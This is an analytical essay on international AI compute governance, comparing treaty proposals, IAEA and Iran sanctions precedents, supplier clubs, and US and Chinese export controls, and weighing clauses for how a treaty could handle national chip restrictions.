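*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes two institutions that would support each other. An International AI Agency would write safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI, much as the IAEA combines inspections with help for civil nuclear power. A Secure Chips Agreement would forbid its members to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. A state that failed to meet them could correct the fault and apply again.

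Belfield's agency would check individual companies and data centres, whereas Trager and colleagues propose certifying whole countries. It would start with light methods, such as comparing companies' published policies with what independent testers found, and add remote monitoring and inspections later. Belfield expects this to take years or decades, and notes that the IAEA needed thirteen years to agree on its model inspection agreement. The export restrictions could work sooner because they need only the few states that control the chip supply chain. Members could also keep up the pressure fairly easily, because chips go out of date too quickly for a state to stay at the frontier by stockpiling them.

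Belfield admits that states without the chips may resent the arrangement, and names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as likely examples. Belfield argues that the agreement would be milder on China than current export controls because it would offer China a way out of them. But Belfield also thinks the agency would probably consist of American allies and exclude China, partly because its members would fear Chinese espionage. Only states in the agency could pass its tests, so if China can't join, it can't qualify however well it behaves, which makes the restriction containment in the strict sense. Belfield's proposal could fix this by letting the agency inspect and certify non-members.

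In the Scher draft, the Coalition Technical Body would do most of the daily work under the US–China Executive Council. Members would send it a register of their large chip clusters within 120 days and update the register every 90 days. They would also need to give it 14 days' notice and get its approval before moving AI chips. The body would keep a list of permitted training methods and could order a pause in a worrying training run.

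| Job | Nuclear system | Belfield's proposal | Scher draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | NPT and IAEA agreements | The agency | The treaty, with changes proposed by the technical body |
| Verifying | IAEA inspectors | The agency | The technical body, plus the United States and China separately |
| Licensing trade | National governments | National governments, bound by the agency's tests | National governments, with the technical body's approval for AI chips |
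| Finding a breach | IAEA Board | Probably the agency | Shared between the coalition and the two powers |
| Deciding the response | Security Council and governments | Chip-exporting states | Coalition members |

Scher and colleagues compare their Executive Council to the IAEA Board. The Board has 35 members and no vetoes, whereas the council would start with two members, the United States and China, and each could veto anything the technical body decides. The council would fund the technical body's regular budget and appoint its director-general, whom it could recall at any time, so an Indian official would reasonably see the staff as American and Chinese employees. The council would also have to approve surprise inspections. Its proactive decisions require consensus, so if approving an inspection counts as a proactive decision, either country could block an inspection of itself.

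The draft relies on the two powers' own intelligence to make up for this, and the technical body would share information about declared training runs with both. That is realistic, because neither government would stop spying on the other, and both would still have their own information if the agency were captured or incompetent. But it does not help Brazil, which has no comparable satellites and would have to believe whichever power it trusted more. The body could share the same information with every member that faced the same limits. The whole membership could also approve the director-general, as the IAEA's General Conference does, and help fund the budget. The two powers would give up little by making these last two changes.

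### From disclosure to sanctions in Iran

Neutral procedures can be slow. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. In November 2003 the IAEA's director-general reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years. The IAEA's Board of Governors did not formally find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, when 22 members voted for the finding, Venezuela voted against it and 12 abstained, including Russia and China. The Board reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006, and the Council imposed its first sanctions on 23 December 2006.

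The finding thus came 37 months after the disclosure, and the sanctions came 52 months after it. In those 52 months, a thousand H100s could complete about 130 training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

Some of the delay was deliberate, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended most of its enrichment work for much of that time. But the talks failed, and in April 2006 Iran announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade for the first time. This was more than three years after the disclosure and eight months before any sanctions.

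A breach of an AI limit should be quicker to establish than Iran's was. Enrichment is legal for a state that declares it, so the Board had to judge what Iran had hidden and why. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP breaks the Scher draft's limit whatever its purpose. The draft also tells members to assume that unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at superintelligence, so they need not argue about intentions. They could still argue over the evidence, for example if a government claimed that the records of a data centre's power use were forged.

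### How snapback reverses the veto

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was designed to avoid both the delay and the veto. Security Council Resolution 2231 ended the earlier UN sanctions but let any participant in the deal bring them back, a procedure called snapback. Security Council Report (2025), from an independent research group, sets out the steps. A participant that suspects a serious violation first complains to the deal's joint commission, which has up to 35 days to settle the matter. If that fails, the participant can notify the Security Council, which must then vote within 30 days on a resolution to *continue* the sanctions relief. The old sanctions return unless that resolution passes.

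Normally the Council votes to impose sanctions, and a single permanent member can veto them. Under snapback, the Council votes on whether to keep sanctions lifted, so a single permanent member can restore them with its veto, and members that oppose sanctions cannot veto their return. The procedure takes at most 65 days.

The United States tried to use snapback in August 2020, two years after it had left the deal. The other powers, including Britain, France and Germany, rejected the American claim (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Few governments would accept that a state could leave an agreement and still use its penalties.

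Britain, France and Germany triggered the procedure themselves in August 2025, a few weeks before the option expired. They offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, dealt with concerns about its uranium stockpile and returned seriously to negotiations. Iran signed a new agreement with the IAEA during the 30 days, but the three governments thought it had not done enough. On 19 September the resolution to continue the relief received four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. Russia and China tried to gain six more months a week later but lost by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

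The UN sanctions on Iran returned only for the governments that accepted the procedure for restoring them. In June 2026 Russia and China still insisted that nobody had validly triggered it, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. By then the committee that oversees the sanctions had stopped working normally. The Council needed consensus to appoint an expert panel to monitor violations, and never got it. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the two countries vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate in September 2026. The drafters of 2015 had made the return of the sanctions automatic but had left their monitoring open to a veto. An AI treaty with an automatic penalty should also make the inspectors' appointment and budget automatic.

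### What a neutral finding adds to enforcement

In 2006 the Council sanctioned Iran after a finding by the IAEA Board, and Russia and China voted for the sanctions. Russia later cancelled a sale of S-300 air-defence missiles to Iran, citing a further Council resolution from 2010. In 2025 the accusers could restore the sanctions based only on their own belief that Iran had seriously broken the deal. The sanctions returned in 30 days, but Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, refused to recognise them.

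The circumstances differed as well as the procedure. By 2025 Russia was at war in Ukraine and needed Iran's help, and the United States had left the deal and bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Still, I doubt a chip supplier would give up a large market just because a rival exporter believed the customer had cheated. Requiring a finding by inspectors should make the coalition more durable, but it slows the response, and it can fail altogether if the states that have to approve the finding are friends of the accused.

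How easily a few states can block action against an outsider depends on which body administers the restrictions. In September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council again, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against the report but could not block it. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council is unlikely to act because both states have vetoes there.

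The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention got around a similar problem by reassigning the job of identifying who had used chemical weapons. A joint investigation with the UN had been doing this in Syria until Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018 the convention's members voted 82 to 24 to give the job to their own organisation. Its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia could not veto the suspension, though it was a mild penalty for gassing civilians.

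Neutral inspectors also can't settle every dispute. In September 2025 China's delegate did not deny that Iran had cut back its compliance, but he blamed the American withdrawal, which had deprived Iran of the economic benefits it was promised. An AI agency could address part of this complaint if it judged suppliers as well as buyers. Inspectors would then report an unexplained failure to deliver chips as they would a hidden cluster, and the buyer would have an official finding to rely on. This should raise the buyer's trust that access will come, which is *q* in the earlier formula.

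### Automatic triggers that only a vote can reverse

The model criterion for AI chips already stops deliveries automatically once inspectors find a breach. A treaty could complete the snapback mechanism by letting members vote only on whether to restart deliveries, but that would change who benefits from a voting rule. Suppose a committee like the Multilateral Fund's has seven chip exporters and seven importers.

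| Rule | Votes needed | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| A vote must impose the restriction | 10, with four from each group | Any four importers can prevent it |
| A vote must lift the restriction | 10, with four from each group | Any four exporters can keep it in place |
| A vote must lift the restriction | 8, from either group | Any seven members can keep it in place |

The double majority protects importers when members must vote to impose a restriction. If the penalty is automatic and members vote only on lifting it, the same rule lets four exporters keep a state cut off, even if every other member thinks the inspectors made a mistake. Drafters who make a penalty automatic should therefore make it easier to lift. If a simple majority of eight votes were enough, the seven importers would need to persuade only one exporter.

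Inspectors could make many mistakes. Suppose they check 1,000 data centres a year, of which five are cheating. If their tests catch 90 percent of cheats and wrongly flag 1 percent of honest sites, they will catch four or five cheats and accuse about ten innocent owners, so more than two-thirds of the alarms will be false. Checking the flagged sites with a second, equally accurate test would leave about four real cases a year and one false alarm every ten years, if the two tests' errors were independent. A treaty could require a pause in new deliveries at the first alarm and give a different team two weeks to confirm it. The pause would end if the second team found nothing, and anything harsher would need a vote.

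Outsiders would have more reason to see such a trigger as neutral than they would snapback, because no rival could set it off alone. They might still object that stopping imports hurts a state without chip factories far more than one that makes its own. To address this, the treaty could forbid the offending state from installing any new AI chips, wherever they came from. If the United States or China were the offender, inspectors at its factories would then have to hold back chips from domestic customers too. Both powers would dislike that, which is some evidence that the rule would be fair.

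The World AI Cooperation Organization could decide when the trigger has been met, since most of its members are outside any Western chip coalition. But it has no inspectors, and the United States would distrust a finding from a body that China founded. Both sides would be more likely to believe a new agency with a mixed staff.

A fixed rule can also punish a state for something it did not cause. Iran told the IAEA Board in September 2026 that it could not give inspectors safe access to its bombed sites because of the American and Israeli strikes. Its critics replied that it had also failed to report on its nuclear material, which it could have done without entering the sites. Under the model criterion for AI chips, refusing an inspection stops deliveries, so a state could bomb a rival's data centre and have the rival's deliveries stopped for refusing to let inspectors into the damaged site.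 The treaty should suspend this penalty for any site that another state has attacked, but still require the owner to account for its chips and let inspectors in once they can enter safely.

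## National export controls that continue alongside a treaty

A state could join an AI treaty, pass every inspection and still be unable to buy chips, because a treaty does not automatically repeal its members' export laws. Trager and colleagues expect this to happen under their own certification scheme. The Scher draft includes a presumption of approval for export licences, but it also leaves in place the laws that require them.

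In the earlier invented example, a state with *q* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.3 gained access worth 50 by joining, against a cost of 30. Suppose national export controls that the treaty doesn't mention still blocked 60 percent of the access it promised. The state would then expect access worth 32 instead of 80 as a member. Joining would gain it only 2, which is less than the cost of 30, so it would stay out.

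### Controls that a new member would still face

The American chip controls began in October 2022, when the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. A year later it extended the equipment rules to 21 other countries under American arms embargoes, according to the trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The law firm Greenberg Traurig explains that the department also began requiring licences for chip sales to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another embargoed country, wherever the company operates.

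Many chips may have reached Chinese companies despite this licence requirement. Quartz (2026) reports concerns that Chinese AI companies obtained Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia after Washington stopped enforcing the Biden diffusion rule in May 2025. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that the requirement was older than the diffusion rule and had applied all along.

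Chinese companies could also rent chips in foreign data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with a "significant volume" of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one. Centres already above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

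The threshold fits poorly with a treaty like the Scher draft. In the 16-bit format that developers often use for training, 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed could finish a prohibited run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 38 days. In the faster low-precision format assumed in the earlier estimates, they would need about 15 days. A Chinese company could therefore carry out such a run without exceeding the threshold. Yet its supplier would need a licence to provide 1,000 chips for running a permitted hospital model, while a Japanese company could train a dangerous model on the same chips without triggering the rule. The bureau says the rule is meant to "undermine the ability of companies headquartered in countries of concern" to train advanced models on American chips.

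The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely routes for smuggling. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company in Jakarta can get chips without the licence its Indonesian competitor needs. The bureau threatens import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system for countries that tolerate evasion.

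AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that on 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces, and technology that is already public would be exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse, for example by systems that autonomously write and modify malware. Public comment closed on 15 November, and exporters must register certain transfers until the final rules appear.

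According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve national defence or core government work. It would also restrict exports of technology for designing AI chips with stacked layers. The ministry said that the list targeted no particular country, but some of China's other controls do. In June, China restricted exports to ten American organisations, which the ministry explained was a response to an American blacklist of "Chinese military companies" (MOFCOM, 2026).

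Alongside its own rules, the United States leads Pax Silica, a group of countries cooperating on the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips. It launched in December 2025 with eleven signatories, apparently chosen for what they could contribute, such as Australian minerals or Emirati capital, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*. By the summer of 2026 it included 24 countries plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. An analyst at CEPA, a Washington research centre, complains that the criteria for joining are unclear and suspects that agreement with American foreign policy counts for more than industrial strength.

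In mid-November, just before the Shenzhen summit, the United States, India and eight other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration (Deccan Chronicle, *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains*, 2026). It creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*, 2026). The declaration is therefore not a denial measure, but its signatories could use the working groups to coordinate such measures later.

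Singapore was among the ten countries that signed the San Francisco declaration, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *美国等10国签署《持久繁荣安全基础旧金山宣言》* (2026). The State Department published the declaration on 15 November, the same day the Commerce Department released the rule putting Singapore under a new licence requirement. Singapore was reviewing that rule two days later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026). Any government deciding how far to trust a promise of access will notice that joining the US supply-chain group did not exempt Singapore from US export controls.

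Smaller states may also have to choose between the two powers. In August the State Department drafted a letter warning 35 governments that joining China's rival framework would probably exclude them from the American coalition, according to ChinaTechNews' *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). Brazil and Indonesia belong to the World AI Cooperation Organization and are also on the new licence list. The bureau gives smuggling as its reason, but officials in Jakarta may suspect that Indonesia was listed partly because of its membership.

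### Supplier clubs beside two treaties

The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew out of meetings that seven nuclear exporters began in 1975, after India's first nuclear test. Its members agree on guidelines for nuclear sales and apply them through national law. Since 1992 they have generally required buyers not recognised as nuclear-weapon states to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. Developing countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty have complained for decades that exporters meeting in private can limit what Article IV promises.

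In September 2008 the group gave them a better argument by exempting India, a nuclear-armed non-party, at American urging. India promised to separate its civil and military programmes, accept inspections of the civil part and continue its moratorium on tests, but it kept eight reactors closed to inspectors. Brazil or Egypt had to open all their nuclear facilities to inspectors to buy the same equipment. The exemption also contradicted a principle that the treaty's members had adopted in 1995, that new supply should require full inspections and a binding promise not to acquire nuclear weapons.

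China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus to allow nuclear trade with India, then built two more reactors in Pakistan, another non-party, arguing that it had promised them before it joined the group in 2004. No state left the treaty over either episode, but both showed treaty members that friendship with a large exporter could secure as much nuclear trade as compliance. An AI treaty should forbid members from giving a non-party better terms than they give a member with the same inspection record.

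The Australia Group coordinates export controls on chemicals and equipment that could help make chemical or biological weapons. It first met in 1985, after Iraq had used poison gas made partly from chemicals bought from Western companies against Iran. Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids parties to maintain trade restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention", and requires them to review their existing rules. In August 1992, to help conclude the negotiations on the convention, Australia announced that the group's members would review their controls, aiming to remove them for parties that fully complied with it.

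More than thirty years later the group still exists, with over forty members and a control list longer than the convention's schedules. Iran, whose soldiers and civilians suffered Iraqi gas attacks, has been among the loudest critics of the controls. Members reply that they refuse few sales and that the controls fulfil their duty never to help anyone make chemical weapons. Both sides can cite the convention, because Article XI doesn't say who decides whether a restriction is incompatible with it.

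The dispute did not stop 193 states from joining the convention, including Iran and China. This is only slightly reassuring for drafters of an AI treaty. Most governments joined the convention to get rid of chemical weapons and could buy ordinary chemicals anyway, whereas access to chips would be a large part of the incentive to join an AI treaty.

China took the general complaint to the United Nations in 2021 with a resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses. The resolution expressed concern about undue restrictions on exports to developing countries, urged states to promote peaceful trade while still meeting their non-proliferation duties, and asked the secretary-general for a report. The General Assembly adopted it on 24 December by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. The United States and most of its allies voted against it, fearing that it would weaken the supplier clubs.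 The Assembly adopted further versions in 2022 and 2024.

The resolution is not binding, and more governments opposed it or abstained than supported it. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and has now drafted AI controls that could keep technology from developing countries, so it seems to object less to export controls than to controls written by others. But 78 governments voted for the resolution, and a treaty that left American controls unchanged would give them a new example to complain about.

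### Four clauses and how to evade them

A treaty could deal with national controls in four ways. The clauses below give each in its simplest form.

| Option | Possible clause |
|---|---|
| Replace | Members shall not apply national restrictions on AI chips, equipment, services or models to a member in good standing. |
| Freeze | Members shall not add to the restrictions in force when they sign, or tighten them. |
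| Lift in steps | Each restriction in the annex ends for a member 30 days after inspectors confirm the matching step. |
| Military exception | Members may refuse supply to the armed forces, intelligence services and weapons makers on a published list. |

Replacing national export controls with the treaty's rules offers an outsider the most. It would also bind China, which could no longer withhold chip-design technology from a compliant member. But an exporter could drop its chip rules and still block sales by other means. In April 2025 Washington restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip through a letter to the company, and Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* notes that no final rule had followed by that summer. A clause that cancelled only published regulations would not have covered the letter. Officials could also blacklist buyers one at a time or leave export applications unanswered. The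 clause should therefore cover any measure, whatever its name, that blocks or delays a permitted sale for more than 60 days.

A company from a non-member state could also exploit replacement by opening a headquarters in a member state and ordering its chips from there. This would be much less useful if the exemption applied to inspected data centres rather than to companies with an address in a member state.

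A freeze on export controls is easier to sign because no country has to give up any it already has. But it would do little for China, which already faces most of the restrictions, and those restrictions would have a greater effect as chips improved. Suppose a rule bans exports of chips more than half as fast as the best one on sale, and negotiators freeze that limit at today's speed. If the best chips doubled in speed every two years, after six years the limit would be one-sixteenth of the best chip's speed. The treaty could raise the limit as Chinese chips improved, but Rhodium points out that this would reward China for backing its own chipmakers, since each Chinese advance would force Washington to relax its controls further.

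If a treaty froze export controls, governments would rush to add more before signing. Basing the freeze on the controls in force when talks began would prevent that. A freeze would also stop exporting countries from closing loopholes. If the United States had frozen its rules in October 2022, it could not have extended them to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries in 2023 or to rented data centres in 2026.

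Lifting controls in steps ties each concession to what inspectors have seen. The steps could follow the ladder of access. Members would drop their limits on renting computing power to a state once it had declared its chips and admitted inspectors, sell it monitored chips after a year of clean inspections, and supply chip-making equipment last, if at all. A state that planned to comply only until it got what it wanted would then have to comply for a long time.

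An exporter could still dispute every confirmation, or lift the listed control while keeping another with the same effect. In January 2016, for example, the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed the main nuclear steps in the 2015 deal, and the United States lifted its nuclear sanctions on foreign companies. But it kept other sanctions that barred most Iranian business from the American financial system. Large European banks stayed away for fear of American fines, and in April the governor of Iran's central bank said that the country had gained almost nothing. The annex to an AI treaty would need to list every control that affects chips, including financial ones, and an inspectors' report should end each control without a further decision by the exporter.

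The military exception is probably unavoidable, because no American government would promise to supply the Chinese army. It is also the easiest clause to stretch. The November rule justifies limits on ordinary data centres by citing weapons design, espionage and disinformation. 박 (2026) reported in *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결* that the San Francisco Declaration commits its signatories to protect sensitive AI technology that could give hostile actors a significant military or intelligence advantage. Almost any large group of AI chips would meet that description.

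A published list of military buyers would be narrower, especially if a supplier had to show an independent panel its reasons for adding a name. In 2019 a WTO panel hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that it could review whether a government had met the conditions of the WTO's security exception. The United States rejects that view, so the treaty would have to state explicitly that the independent panel can review a supplier's reasons.

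Even a well-written list of buyers would leave a large gap, because an army can rent computing power from a civilian company. Inspectors who look for prohibited training runs don't learn what users ask a finished model to do, and checking every request would expose business and medical secrets. Limiting the number of chips each member may buy would restrain military use more reliably than a list, but members would have to accept that a compliant rival's army would still get some benefit from its chips.

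The best combination is probably to lift controls on rented computing power and monitored chips in stages, freeze controls on chip-making equipment, and allow a listed military exception. The treaty would not fully replace national controls, but China would at least know which ones would end, when, and on whose evidence.

### Speed, reach and trust

National agencies can act much faster than a treaty body is likely to. The Commerce Department filed its November rule on a Monday and put it into force that Thursday. In June 2026 it barred foreigners from using two AI models, and by 6 July it had withdrawn its order on Anthropic's core models, according to bulletins from the Shenzhen Commerce Development Promotion Centre. But a foreign customer would have lost and regained access within weeks because of one government's decisions.

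Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims authority over chips made abroad with American software or equipment, including a Taiwanese chip bound for a Malaysian data centre. If the United States repealed its chip laws, the treaty would have to rely on each supplier country's own law, and buyers would have an obvious reason to go to countries with weak laws or few customs officers. A foreign company might also fear losing access to American technology more than it fears a treaty secretariat.

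Keeping these powers unchanged reduces trust, partly because Washington has used them for several purposes. Rhodium distinguishes controls meant to hold back China's chip industry from those meant as bargaining chips. In July 2025, American officials said the H20 ban had always been a bargaining chip, though they had not said so when they imposed it. The Treasury, which also negotiates with China over trade, wrote the November rule with the National Security Council, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Chinese officials therefore have little way of knowing which controls might be lifted if safety concerns were resolved.

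The treaty could keep most of the speed and reach of national export controls by leaving the laws in place and changing what triggers them. American law would continue to cover foreign-made chips, with an exemption for members in good standing. If inspectors found that a member had violated the treaty, its exemption would be suspended and the Commerce Department could act against it the same day. Controls on countries outside the treaty would stay at full strength, subject to the treaty's criteria.

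Governments would still want to act on secret intelligence before inspectors had confirmed it. The treaty could let them hold deliveries for 14 days, at most twice a year for each buyer, while a team visited the site. An innocent buyer would then face no more than 28 days of delay a year, or 8 percent of the year. A longer hold would require a finding. Some guilty buyers would still receive deliveries because the evidence against them was too secret to share. That would weaken enforcement, but less than having China outside the treaty, where inspectors could not visit.

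### Whether wording can change how denial looks

A Chinese official may not care how carefully the clauses distinguish the aim of safety from the aim of supremacy. The United States and China are rivals, American officials say they want to stay ahead, and China would lose a great deal if it were denied chips. On this view, outsiders judge motive by rivalry and past conduct, so denying them chips will look like containment however the clauses are worded.

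Recent Chinese statements support the objection. In July 2026 the American communications regulator barred new models of foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots from the US market, whatever their country of origin. According to a translation by the newsletter Sinocism (2026), China's commerce ministry replied that the measures "fly the banner" of non-discrimination but in substance suppress Chinese companies. The complaint had some merit, because China makes most of the world's solar inverters and a ban on all foreign models would hit it hardest.

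Tracking AI goods can arouse the same suspicion as refusing to export them. In September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman answered a question about an American pilot project in Panama to verify the origin and custody of AI cargo, and Xinhua published his answer under the title *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026). American descriptions of Pax Silica don't ease this suspicion. The State Department said that it was "not about isolating others", as LatestLY reported, but Jacob Helberg, the official in charge, presented it as part of winning the AI race in remarks published by the Hudson Institute. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the signatories "an exclusive small circle".

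Neutral wording is easy to write, and Beijing is right to discount it. But a treaty also requires governments to act. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished signals that harm the sender immediately from those that harm it only if it later backs down. The United States would send the first kind if it stopped its own largest training runs and admitted inspectors to its data centres. It would send the second kind if it gave up the right to block sales to compliant members, because breaking its word later would harm it. These steps are all conduct, which is what outsiders will judge, according to the objection.

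India offers some evidence that the way supplier clubs treat an outsider can change its attitude. For decades it denounced the clubs as discriminatory. After the 2008 exemption it sought to join them, and between 2016 and 2018 it entered the groups covering missiles, conventional arms and chemicals (the last being the Australia Group). But India was also moving closer to the United States because both worried about China, which may also explain the change. The exemption rewarded India for its importance as much as for its behaviour, which makes it a poor model for a neutral treaty.

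Governments' actions after a binding step would be better evidence. If the objection is correct, Beijing would refuse inspections and keep its companies away from foreign chips even after Washington had accepted equal limits and kept its promises. If Beijing is instead responding to Washington's conduct, Chinese cooperation should increase when Washington keeps a commitment and fall when it breaks one. Countries without a large chip industry, such as Brazil or Indonesia, would be a useful comparison because they have less reason than China to refuse foreign chips to protect domestic producers. Official statements would be weaker evidence, since a government may keep denouncing a rule while quietly using it.

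Washington could test this before anyone signs a treaty. It could waive the November licence requirement at a few data centres in Malaysia or Singapore if neutral inspectors check the training runs there, and promise in writing to keep the waiver for two years unless the inspectors find a breach. American companies renting chips at the same sites would accept the same checks. The chips would stay outside China, and the operator could cut off a violator within minutes. Beijing has already told companies to keep most of their licensed H200s outside the mainland, so protecting its chipmakers would be a less convincing reason to refuse. If Beijing still forbade Chinese companies to rent there, even a well-drafted treaty clause probably wouldn't persuade it.
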